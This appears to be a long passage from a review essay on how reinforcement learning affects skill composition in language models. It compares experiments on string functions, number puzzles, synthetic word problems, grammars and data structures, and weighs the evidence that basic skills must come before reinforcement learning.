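Yuan and colleagues offer two reasons why earlier work found that reinforcement learning adds no new ability. First, if the base model can already solve the training problems within a reasonable number of attempts, training puts little pressure on it to learn anything new. Second, a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can hide a real gain on the hard ones. They call this the "reranking illusion". For example, if a tenth of a benchmark's problems are as hard as Level 5 and pass@1024 on those rises by 25 points, the average rises by only 2.5 points. A loss of 3 points on the other problems, perhaps because the trained model gives less varied answers, would more than cancel that gain.

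Their own results illustrate both reasons. In the same trained model, reinforcement learning seems only to amplify existing abilities at Level 2 but to do something more at Level 5. The model rewarded only on single functions performs much like the starting model at almost every level. They think the lack of an explicit reward for composition may also explain a negative result from Sun and colleagues. This remains a conjecture about the other studies, because their experiments showed that an average can hide a gain but did not find a hidden gain in the benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used.

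### Transfer to a number puzzle

Yuan and colleagues used the Countdown number puzzle to test whether reinforcement learning had taught a general ability to compose, which might help on a task with quite different basic skills. For example, given 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, one solution is 95 + 18 − 14. A puzzle's level is the number of integers given, which is at least two.

The experiment compared four models. RFT had taught all four the string functions and three of them the basic skills of Countdown as well. None had been trained on Countdown with reinforcement learning.

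| Countdown basics taught? | Reinforcement learning on strings | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No | One and two functions | Complete failure |
| Yes | None | About 17% |
| Yes | One function | About 20% |
| Yes | One and two functions | 35% |

With four numbers, the last model solved about 6% of attempts, and the others were close to zero.

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. Both models had learned the same basic skills and both were trained on string problems with reinforcement learning, so the rise from 20% to 35% came from including two-function problems. This is good evidence of transfer, at least from one small artificial task to another, but it is less clear what transferred. Yuan and colleagues describe a "meta-skill" of composition, but a simpler habit, such as working through a problem in several steps before answering, could have had the same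 effect.

The complete failure in the first row is their evidence that a model needs the target task's basic skills. This interpretation is uncertain because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model can already add and subtract.

Fine-tuning on Countdown taught the answer format as well as the arithmetic, since Countdown required an expression between tags while the string problems required JSON, a structured data format. None of the four models is the original Llama, so the comparison can't separate the effects of missing arithmetic from those of a lost format or narrow training on strings.

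Accuracy by level also provides little information about which compositions a model can handle. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) argue that researchers often confuse composition with the ability to solve longer problems. They represented each Countdown solution as a tree. The tree for (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced, while the tree for a − (b × (c + d)) leans to the right. With reinforcement learning, models generalised to more numbers and to tree shapes absent from training, but they mastered shallow, balanced trees first and remained less reliable on trees that lean to the right, even at the same depth. The higher levels of the string task mostly make the problem longer, so they test less of this variation in structure.

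### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

Cheng and colleagues studied skills closer to everyday uses of language models. They generated biographies of imaginary people, linked by 39 relations such as "boss", "sibling" and "pet". Because the people do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them in pretraining.

The two basic skills are recall, which is answering from facts stored in the model's weights during training, and reading, which is answering from new facts in the prompt. The combined task requires both. For example, to name the pet of Allison Hill's boss, a model might have to recall that her boss is Lindsey Johnson and then find Johnson's pet in the prompt.

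These basic skills are more complex than a single string function, because questions that need only recall, or only reading, can already involve several relations in a row. The model therefore practises chaining before reinforcement learning begins, and then only has to learn to combine recall with reading. This makes the experiment a weaker test of whether composition can arise from single operations, but perhaps a more realistic one, since real pretraining data also contain plenty of chained reasoning.

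Some test questions use sequences of relations that appeared in training, others put familiar relations in a new sequence, and the hardest include at least one relation absent from the training set. Supervised fine-tuning directly on the combined task gave about 90% accuracy on familiar facts and sequences but only 18% on novel ones, so the model had learned the training patterns without learning a method that worked beyond them.

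### Removing one of the skills

The removal test is the most direct evidence here for claim 1, that reinforcement learning needs the basic skills. Cheng and colleagues taught one model both skills, one only recall and one only reading, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions. The model with both skills roughly doubled its accuracy, rising in one set of runs from 24.1% to 50.9% on questions with unseen relations. The models with a single skill did not generalise significantly.

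The researchers also tested whether the model with both skills did better only because it started with more successes to learn from. They fine-tuned two further models on 10% and 20% of the combined questions, which gave them a similar starting accuracy. Reinforcement learning barely improved these models. Even the models with only one skill gained more, despite starting with lower accuracy.

A possible explanation is that, as in the earlier example, the average doesn't show how the successes are spread. A model that has memorised certain sequences of relations may answer those every time and fail on everything else, which leaves it little to learn from, whereas a model that combines recall and reading unreliably will answer many questions correctly some of the time. The researchers did not test this explanation.

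The experiments varied how well the model had learned the separate skills before reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps of supervised training, reinforcement learning generalised poorly. After 2,000 steps it worked far better, and the benefit peaked at around 3,000 steps and then levelled off. Between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, accuracy on the combined task before reinforcement learning improved only moderately, so measuring that alone would have missed most of the change.

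The evidence from Cheng and colleagues supports the weak form of claim 1, that learning without the basic skills is very inefficient, but not their stronger conclusion that the basic skills are a strict prerequisite. A model can't deduce an invented fact, and it is very unlikely to learn one from a reward that only marks answers right or wrong, so the experiment's design almost guarantees that a model without the facts will fail. The same is true of string functions with meaningless names. Removing the reading skill is more informative, because reading is a general procedure that a model might conceivably discover by trial and error, and the model still failed to discover it. But each model had only 12,800 questions, and the models with one skill did improve somewhat. Yuan and colleagues are more careful and call prior basic skills only sufficient.

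### Equal data, and a stronger supervised rival

In one of the main comparisons, Cheng and colleagues give the skills-first model more data. It trains on the full set of recall and reading questions, while the other model trains on a pool of combined questions split between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both models receive the same questions for reinforcement learning.

Another experiment removes the difference in the amount of data. The researchers set aside about 90,000 combined questions for reinforcement learning, then gave both models the same number of supervised examples, with the same mix of short and long chains. The skills-first model did better at every dataset size they tried, down to about 18,000 examples, so its advantage does not depend on extra data.

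It does depend on the kind of test. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and for a replication with Llama-3.2-1B.

| Model and training | Familiar sequences | New sequences | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, separate skills | 26.8 | 26.9 | 22.4 |
| Qwen, separate skills, then reinforcement learning | 82.0 | 66.7 | 50.5 |
| Qwen, combined task | 71.9 | 60.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen, combined task, then reinforcement learning | 79.3 | 67.4 | 33.1 |
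| Llama, separate skills | 14.9 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Llama, separate skills, then reinforcement learning | 74.9 | 58.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama, combined task | 51.3 | 41.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama, combined task, then reinforcement learning | 83.8 | 71.5 | 17.1 |

On unseen relations, the skills-first Llama model scored 36.9%, against 10.5% for a model with supervised training on the combined task. A model that also had reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison, and it scored 17.1%. But that model beat the skills-first model by 9 and 13 points on the other two kinds of question. The advantage was also limited with Qwen. Over three runs, the skills-first model was clearly better on unseen relations, averaging 48.8% against 31.5% for the comparison model, but the two were practically level on new sequences of familiar relations.

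This result is hard to explain by composition alone, because new sequences are the most direct test of recombining known parts. The advantage appears when the model must also handle an unseen relation. In a separate measurement, models trained on reading alone answered 69.5% of reading questions with unseen relations, while models trained on recall alone answered only 3.7% of the equivalent recall questions. This suggests that much of the skills-first model's lead may come from a reading skill that works on any relation, which training on the combined task did not teach as well.

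The researchers took a model that already had both skills and trained it further on the same 12,800 combined questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised training did best on familiar sequences, but reinforcement learning was more than twice as accurate on unseen relations. This looks like strong support for claim 3.

A different supervised recipe came much closer. When the researchers mixed recall, reading and combined questions in a single round of supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 80.1%, 62.9% and 43.3% on the three kinds of test. Training the skills separately and then using reinforcement learning gave 73.1%, 60.9% and 50.9%. Reinforcement learning led by 7.6 points on the third test, which used unseen relations, but trailed by 7.0 and 2.0 points on the first two. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers rarely have enough worked examples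 of the combined task to make such a mixture. That is a good practical reason to prefer reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that supervised training cannot generalise.

Reinforcement learning on the separate skills did little to improve performance on the combined task. A model given supervised training and then reinforcement learning on recall and reading scored about 28% on all three kinds of test. As with the string functions, the model needed rewards for combining the skills.

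The pass@k results again suggest that reinforcement learning did more than rerank answers the model could already produce. After reinforcement learning, the skills-first model stayed well ahead of its starting version with up to 512 attempts per question. For the model that began with supervised training on the combined task, the starting version caught up by about 32 attempts. The skills-first model's errors also changed. Among questions it got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, 86% of the first errors before training were in reading, typically less than a fifth of the way through the chain. After training, 70% were in recall, and they came on average 72% of the way through. Like the string model, it had become better at connecting the steps and now failed mostly on a basic skill.

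### When the skills are there and training still fails

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a case where having the basic skills was not enough for reinforcement learning to work. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with 11 numbers, written in arbitrary symbols. The model learned to carry out a series of operations and to work backwards to an unknown starting value. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five of these tasks, with each answer feeding into the next.

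When the fine-tuning data included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on the longer chains. Without those problems, it did not improve accuracy, even though the model had the individual skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe their result as "in tension" with the string experiment and conclude that reinforcement learning did not teach composition from scratch.

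Differences between the two experiments may explain their conflicting results. Yuan and colleagues rewarded problems that combined two functions, the easiest kind of composition, and their starting model could already solve some of them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a smaller model and started with chains of at least three parts. Their arithmetic task also has only 11 possible answers, so a model that guesses is right about one time in eleven, and the reward then reinforces whatever faulty working came before the guess. In the string task used by Yuan and colleagues, a random guess is almost never right. Repeating the arithmetic experiment with rewards for two-part problems would show whether starting with three parts was too hard.

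In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model solve the simpler parts of a problem and combined its answers into training examples, without using reference solutions to the full problem. They found that a short supervised warm-up on these examples can get reinforcement learning started on tasks that combine skills the model already has, particularly when direct attempts rarely succeed. Such a model needs some experience of combining its skills before it succeeds often enough to learn from rewards.

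So separate skills are sufficient only if the training rewards compositions of them and the easiest compositions are already within the model's reach. Learning the skills separately can put those compositions within reach, as it did for the string functions, but doesn't guarantee it.

The two main experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, but *Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect in models with 4 to 30 billion, which makes model size less of a concern. Adding two-part problems to reinforcement learning raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4% in the smallest model and from 58.5% to 78.4% in the largest. This shows that practice on short compositions helps with longer ones, but because these models had ordinary pretraining, it doesn't show which basic skills made that possible.

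A more serious limitation is that Yuan and colleagues use fine-tuning in place of pretraining. They present their result as a lesson for building base models, but their first stage is a short period of concentrated training on 25 functions, using a model already pretrained on an enormous body of text. In pretraining, a skill may appear only occasionally among unrelated material, often already combined with other skills. Zhang and colleagues address this by pretraining small models from scratch, so they know exactly which operations and combinations each model has seen.

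## Models pretrained from scratch on known data

Only researchers who pretrain their own models can vary the pretraining. They can pretrain several models on data that differ in one respect, give each the same reinforcement learning, and attribute any difference in the results to that difference in the data.

Pretraining models from scratch makes these experiments less realistic. Few groups can afford to pretrain dozens of large models, so the experiments use models with at most about a billion parameters and mostly artificial data.

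### Word problems with every step checked

Zhang and colleagues use models with 100 million parameters, pretrained on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. A program builds a graph of quantities that depend on one another through basic arithmetic, then turns it into a story about a zoo, a city's schools or a film festival and adds a worked solution. The number of operations measures the difficulty. For example, a problem might say that a zoo has 3 lions and twice as many elephants, and ask for the total number of animals. The solution takes two operations, 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 + 6 = 9. The story may not state that the total is lions plus elephants, so the model has to know this about zoos.

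The model writes its solution as a series of definitions, which software converts back into a graph. An attempt counts as correct only if every quantity has the right value and is derived from the right quantities.

### The edge of competence

In the difficulty experiment, the pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the base model could solve nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four bands: 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14 or 17 to 20 operations.

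On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever difficulty band it trained on. This fits amplification, though pass@128 was already so high that it had little room to rise. On longer problems, the effect on pass@128 depended on the band. Training on 11–14 operations raised it by up to 42 points, both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. During training, the reward rose for the 9–12 and 11–14 bands but stagnated for the easiest and hardest bands, probably because the answers in most groups there were all right or all wrong.

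Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", meaning tasks that are "difficult but not yet out of reach". They suggest choosing problems that the model usually fails on a single try but solves at least once in many attempts. The edge moves as the model improves, so a developer would need to measure it again from time to time.

The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is the best evidence here for claim 2, that reinforcement learning can produce abilities the base model lacked, because neither training stage in this run included problems that long. Compounding errors alone would not explain why the base model failed on them. If it solves 99% of ten-operation problems within 128 attempts, and all problems of that length are equally hard, it must succeed on about 3.5% of single attempts, which implies that it gets each operation right about 71.5% of the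 time. At that rate it should solve more than half of the 15-operation problems and about 15% of the 20-operation problems within 128 attempts, but it solved almost none. The model seems to have had trouble continuing a solution past the lengths it had practised, and reinforcement learning on slightly longer problems largely fixed that.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the reinforcement learning problems fixed at 11–14 operations and varied how much of the pretraining data came from its longest problems, which had about 8 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning achieved little when the pretraining data contained almost none of these problems. It helped most when they made up 20% of the data, raising pass@128 by over 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, and helped less when their share was larger.

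The final score kept rising with more hard data, even as the part due to reinforcement learning shrank. The smaller gain from reinforcement learning therefore isn't a reason for a developer to hold back hard problems so that reinforcement learning can add more.

The poor result with almost no long problems also suggests that supplying only the simplest skills may not be enough. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) similarly found, on other synthetic tasks, that models that reliably performed every basic skill could fail to improve if they never sampled a complete solution during training.

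### How much exposure a new setting needs

A second experiment measured how much pretraining data from a setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can help it there. Every model was pretrained on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems with only two operations made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, both with 2 to 20 operations.

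When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve them. At 1%, it worked even for problems with 20 operations, and Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 60 points in pass@128. They advise developers to cover basic knowledge and skills broadly, at a density of around 1%, rather than to collect complex examples.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than that advice. The model had already learned arithmetic and how to chain 20 operations from the zoo problems. From the two-operation school examples, it learned how to interpret stories about schools, such as which kinds of school make up a city's total. The result is good evidence that a model needs some knowledge of a setting before reinforcement learning can extend its reasoning there, but it is not evidence that two-operation examples are enough for a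 model that has never seen a long chain in any setting.

The 1% figure also depends on how complex the examples are. In another run, school problems made up only 0.1% of the pretraining data but had up to 20 operations, making them as complex as the test problems. Reinforcement learning then improved the model on school problems even when it used only zoo problems.

The reinforcement learning data matter too. Zhang and colleagues took a model whose pretraining data included 1% two-operation school examples and varied the share of school problems in reinforcement learning. At 0% or 1%, the model's skills transferred little to the school setting, but at 10%, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points. The few school examples in pretraining were enough only when reinforcement learning also included enough school problems.

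### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Because their software can check each step, Zhang and colleagues could try a mixed reward:

R = α × R_answer + (1 − α) × R_steps

R_answer is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and R_steps is the share of correct steps. The best balance was α = 0.2. An attempt with the right answer but only six of ten steps correct then earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, while one with a wrong answer but nine of ten steps correct earns 0.72. A reward for the answer alone would give them 1 and 0. The mixed reward also lets the model learn from a group in which every attempt has the wrong answer, as long as some attempts have a larger share of correct steps than others.

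After training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, models whose reward included step checks scored 4 to 5 points higher at pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20. A stricter version, which rewarded a correct answer only if every step was right, also helped substantially. Part of the gain may come from how closely the reward matches the test, which also requires every step to be right. The method needs a reference solution detailed enough for a program to check each step against it, which few real problems have.

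### A grammar that exposes shortcuts

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the software compares each solution with one correct graph. Abdulsalam and colleagues designed a task in which software can also recognise valid steps that the model invented. It uses a grammar with 20 letters and rules that each expand one letter into a string of two to six letters. No two rules produce the same string, so each of these strings contracts to exactly one letter. A small transformer first learns to predict random chains of expansions and contractions, with one rule per step. In reinforcement learning, it receives a string built by repeated expansion and is rewarded for reducing it to the original letter.

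Suppose the rules include a → bc, b → dff and c → ae. A model contracting a string can then take four kinds of step:

- A primitive step undoes one rule, as when dff becomes b.
- A macro step does the work of several primitive steps in sequence. For example, bae becomes a, because ae contracts to c and bc then contracts to a.
- A parallel step performs independent contractions at once, as when dffae becomes bc.
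- A spurious step is invalid. Turning dae into b is an example, because no series of contractions leads from one to the other.

The model may write at most 256 tokens. At the first of five difficulty levels, a solution made of primitive steps fits within this limit. Each higher level needs one more primitive step than the level before, so the model must find shortcuts. Reinforcement learning used only the first three levels.

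Early in reinforcement learning, successful attempts consisted mostly of primitive steps, which became more reliable. Macro steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered primitive steps. Parallel steps appeared later. The model found new macros throughout training, but by the end most of the macros in its solutions came from the stock it had already built up.

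With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 62.5% of problems at the first level, 18.75% at the second, 6.25% at the third and none at the fourth and fifth. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the fourth and fifth levels within 16 attempts. Each level had only 16 test problems, but the base model failed every attempt at the fourth and fifth levels, so its average success rate at each was below about 1 in 5,500, at the 95% confidence level.

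A model that applies one rule at a time can't finish a level 5 problem within the 256-token limit, however many attempts it gets. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of these problems this way. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can create shorter procedures that never appeared in pretraining, but it is weaker evidence that the model can now solve problems it couldn't have solved at any length.

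### Why GRPO filters out invalid shortcuts

The reward in this task does not depend on whether individual steps are valid, so an attempt with an invalid step can still be rewarded if it ends on the right letter. RFT, which produced many such steps, improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off. This comparison is better controlled than the one with string functions, because both methods used the same problems, group size, optimiser and penalty for drifting from the base model.

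Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by working out how GRPO treats any feature of an attempt, such as a particular spurious step. Suppose n of the G attempts in a group succeed. The feature appears in k⁺ of the successful attempts and k⁻ of the failed ones. Leaving aside details such as the limits on the size of an update, GRPO changes the feature's frequency in proportion to

√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

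The sign depends on the difference in the brackets, which is the feature's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures. Suppose two attempts in a group of eight succeed, and a spurious step appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. The difference is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, so GRPO makes the step less likely. RFT doesn't compare successes with failures, so the model learns to imitate the spurious step in the successful attempt.

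Invalid steps tend to be more common in failed attempts because they usually lead to a string that no longer contracts to the right letter. A wrong shortcut that regularly earned the reward would be more common in successful attempts, and GRPO would make it more likely. With unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT would initially push the model in the same direction as a basic form of reinforcement learning, so GRPO's advantage in this experiment comes from training on limited samples over many rounds. This result supports claim 3, that supervised training generalises less well, but only where the supervised method copies the model's own unfiltered working.

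### Practice in chains

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining data to find out what the base model needs. A setting, ρ, multiplies the weight given to contractions when the next step is chosen. For example, if a string allows three expansions and one contraction, all otherwise equally weighted, the next step is a contraction one time in four at ρ = 1 and four times in seven at ρ = 4. Reinforcement learning never reliably led to macro or parallel steps when ρ was low, but these steps appeared earlier and in greater numbers as ρ increased.

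Raising ρ makes contractions more common in the data and also makes a contraction more likely to follow another one. A data set built to separate these effects had about the same overall share of contractions as at ρ = 2 but fewer in a row. A model pretrained on it behaved like the model with ρ = 1. So whether the basic operation appeared in chains in the pretraining data mattered more than how often it appeared.

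This requirement is more specific than those the recipe usually includes. It is consistent with the failure Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported when their fine-tuning data contained no two-part problems. However, the grammar result comes from one comparison at one setting. Even the least helpful data consisted of connected chains of steps, so the experiment did not test practice on isolated steps.

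A test on Qwen3-4B, a released model with 4 billion parameters, checked whether a larger model also learns shortcuts through reinforcement learning. The task was to simplify logic circuits. Suppose one gate computes B ⊕ B, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", and the next computes A ⊕ (B ⊕ B). Since B ⊕ B is always false, the result is A. A model can simplify one gate at a time or take a macro step straight to A. The gates had meaningless names, and supervised fine-tuning taught the model what each one does and how to eliminate single gates. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

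After fine-tuning alone, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that needed no shortcut, but it rarely solved harder ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four harder levels, respectively, within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid macro.

Two of the macros required in training worked on all 42 test circuits where they applied, even though the variable names were new. A third, which replaces "X or (Y ⊕ Y)" with X, was never required in training, but the model applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits. The model did not use a fourth, which replaces "(X and Y) or X" with X, on any of the 11 circuits where it would have helped. This rule is standard in logic textbooks, so Qwen's pretraining data probably included it. The model's failure to use it suggests that GRPO was extending shortcuts the model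 had practised, not simply drawing out all the logic it had already learned.

### Which habits become dominant

The grammar and the arithmetic problems each offer one way of working, but real pretraining data contain many. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied which of these reinforcement learning selects. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and collections of solved problems in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as short programs, each in its own style, while OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary language. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on grade-school problems from GSM8K, in most runs using PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO.

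A 150-million-parameter model that had learned all three formats switched almost entirely to writing its answers as TinyGSM-style programs during its first pass through the training problems. Pass@1 improved most during this switch, but pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the base model, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language, and pass@64 held steady with about the same pass@1.

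Reinforcement learning does not always favor the format that was most common beforehand. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, yet reinforcement learning moved it to TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues then increased the passes over OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining from four to eight. The new base model produced a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. This time, reinforcement learning settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and produced a worse model. A developer who measured only the formats and their accuracy before reinforcement learning would not have predicted this change.

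These results fit the amplification view well, because the winning format was always one that the model already used. However, the experiment was not designed to detect new compositions, and findings about formats may not apply to skills. Some of the improvement also went beyond format. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, billion-parameter models did better on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. Scores rose from 33.4% to 43.6% for a model pretrained with TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2, and from 4.8% to 9.6% for one whose only collection of solved problems was TinyGSM. OpenMathInstruct2 includes problems modelled on the same source as MATH-500, so the higher-scoring model had already been trained on similar problems.

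Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on generated lines of analysis, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it more often promoted correct moves that had been unlikely, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already the most likely. This helps to explain why pass@1 rose in every run while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

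"Unlikely" here means any move with a probability below 5%, which is a loose threshold. A model that gives a move a probability of 1% has a 72% chance of playing it at least once in 128 attempts, so many of these discoveries would count as amplification by the pass@128 standard.

Shen and colleagues also found that, among their chess models, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher pass@1 after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. They saw the same pattern in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. The chess models all learned from the same kind of data, so a lower loss probably went with better coverage. That would explain the apparent conflict with the argument by Chen, Huang and colleagues that the loss is the wrong measure to track. The loss is less useful for choosing between data sets with different contents, and it can't be used to identify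 which skill a model lacks.

### Would 1% be enough elsewhere?

Zhang and colleagues tested exposures of 0.1% and 1% but nothing between them. They pretrained every model on 10 billion tokens, so they can't separate the effect of the share of the data from the effect of the number of examples. One per cent of their data is 100 million tokens, which would be less than 0.002% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens. One per cent of Olmo 3's data would be 59 billion tokens. Skills can't all need a 1% share, because a data set has room for only a hundred separate skills at that share. The number of examples is more likely to matter than the share, and larger models may need fewer examples.

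How much exposure a model needs in pretraining also depends on how much reinforcement learning follows. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on nine million text puzzles in which a familiar tool usually works, such as a key for a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed, and after two failures the player should switch to another tool. They controlled how often the pretraining data showed this switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned to switch. With four or eight times as much reinforcement learning, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level succeeded.

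The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one success with the new action, calculated from the base model before training. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance. On the standard budget of 102,400 attempts in groups of four, that means roughly one success in 2,900 attempts. With four times the budget, about one in 11,700 would be enough. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues note that the figure of 35 is specific to their puzzles and training set-up. By the same logic, 0.1% exposure might have been enough for the school problems with a longer run, provided the model could solve at least a few of them.

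Outcomes also varied among runs near the threshold, and almost all of these runs learned the switch for every type of obstacle or for none. An experiment with only a few runs could therefore put the threshold in the wrong place.

Task size also matters. The parity proof by Tsilivis and colleagues assumes that worked examples are not exponentially rare relative to the length of the input, so it sets no fixed percentage.

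Model size could change the results in less predictable ways. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a billion-parameter model, less than seven times the size of the smaller one, on the same three collections. This time, reinforcement learning favoured answers in ordinary language over TinyGSM programs, even though such answers were the least common before reinforcement learning and TinyGSM answers were more accurate. The larger model also ended up more accurate than the smaller one. A trial on the smaller model would have led a developer to expect the wrong format.

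## Whether basic skills should be practised alone or in combination

"Basic skills first" can mean that a model needs a skill before reinforcement learning begins, or that developers should teach each skill alone before combining it with others. For example, one model might learn to delete vowels from a string through thousands of problems that involve only that step, while another might learn it through problems that combine it with two other steps. Both models would have the skill when reinforcement learning begins, but only the first would have practised it alone.

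In the string experiment, Yuan and colleagues taught each function alone and then taught combinations of them using rewards. They did not test whether practising the functions in combination from the start would have worked as well or better.

### Rewarding single operations or whole sequences

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by Yu He, Ellen Vitercik and colleagues, compares practising skills alone with practising them in combination during reinforcement learning. The tasks involve common data structures, such as arrays and search trees. In a single-operation problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a sequence, it might then have to delete the element at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model earns a reward only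 if the final array is right.

The sequences have three levels of difficulty. The easiest repeat one operation, insertion. The next level mixes insertions with deletions, so the model must apply each operation to the result of the previous one. At the hardest level, the work splits into branches that the model must later merge. The model builds a segment tree by repeatedly halving a list of numbers, summarising each piece and combining the summaries.

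One entry in each summary is the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. For the list 2, −1, 3, −5, the best run in the left half sums to 2 and the best in the right half sums to 3, but the best run in the whole list (2, −1, 3) crosses the middle and sums to 4. To find this sum, the model has to retrieve results from both halves, which may be far apart in its answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with GRPO on either single operations or sequences of operations, for the same number of steps. Training on single operations often made the model better at them but improved its performance on sequences little or not at all. Training on sequences substantially improved its performance on sequences and left it about as good at single operations as training on them directly did. Two other models, from the OLMo and Llama families, showed the same pattern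 on mixed insertions and deletions.

The gap was widest for segment trees, but that comparison is uneven because the starting model already solved nearly all the single operations. If a model succeeds on 98% of attempts, all five attempts in a group succeed about 90% of the time, and such a group gives GRPO no training signal. The result does show that a model can perform every operation almost perfectly and still fail at the whole task, as Qu also found. The runs lasted only 30 training steps, so the experiment can't rule out slower transfer from single operations.

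Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found a similar gap in runs of 300 steps. They used the string functions from Yuan and colleagues and first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct solutions to three-function problems. The resulting model solved 4.8% of new four-function problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 14.8% when it used single functions and to 42.6% when it used three-function problems.

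The three-function problems had an advantage because they were closer in length to the test and each attempt gave practice in three functions instead of one. Errors also compound across a sequence, which exaggerates the difference. If errors were independent, the scores of 14.8% and 42.6% would correspond to getting each function right 62% and 81% of the time. But Kong and colleagues report that training on combinations matched training directly on single functions when they tested the functions one at a time. So the difference seems to lie in how well the model applies a function inside a sequence.

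### Why low error on single steps guarantees little

Yu He and colleagues offer an explanation. Let ε be the model's average error rate on single-operation practice problems. Under their assumptions, the chance of failing a whole sequence is at most

C × ε

where C measures how badly the practice problems match the situations that arise in sequences. A situation here means an operation together with its input. For each situation, one divides the expected number of times it comes up in a correct sequence by its share of the practice problems, and C is the largest of these ratios. It can't be smaller than the number of steps. With ten steps, perfectly matched practice and an error rate of 1%, the model fails at most 10% of sequences.

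Poor matching can make the guarantee useless. If every sequence includes one deletion from a tree that earlier steps have reshaped, but such deletions make up only 1% of the practice problems, then C is at least 100. A model with a 1% error rate on the practice problems could then fail every sequence and still satisfy the bound. This happens if the model gets all such deletions wrong and everything else right.

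When a task branches, two steps can be ready at the same time, and the model must choose between them. Practice on single operations never includes this choice, so a model that makes no errors on single operations may still fail the whole task.

Good performance on sequences is a much stronger guarantee of good performance on single operations than the other way round, because the first step of a sequence is itself a single-operation problem. If a mistake in that step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that fails 10% of sequences can fail at most 10% of first steps, however long the sequences are. This limit applies only to the kinds of situation that occur at the start of a sequence.

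The argument compares what success on one kind of problem implies about success on the other. It does not describe how training changes a model, so it can't prove that practice on single operations will fail to transfer. It also assumes that a step is no harder inside a long problem than alone, which is probably too optimistic. Still, it fits the string results well, since later steps often receive longer strings than single-function practice provides. Developers might therefore get more from single-step practice by taking inputs from the middle of real sequences, but neither study tests this.

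The data-structure tasks also support claim 3, that supervised training on compositions generalises less well. In the string experiment, RFT trained the model on its own working, which could be muddled. Yu He and colleagues instead fine-tuned their model on solutions a program had written from templates, with every step correct. The model did well on problems of the training length but much worse on longer ones, while a model trained with reinforcement learning held up better. Clean solutions were therefore not enough to make supervised training generalise here, although more varied solutions from a stronger model might do better than a rigid template.

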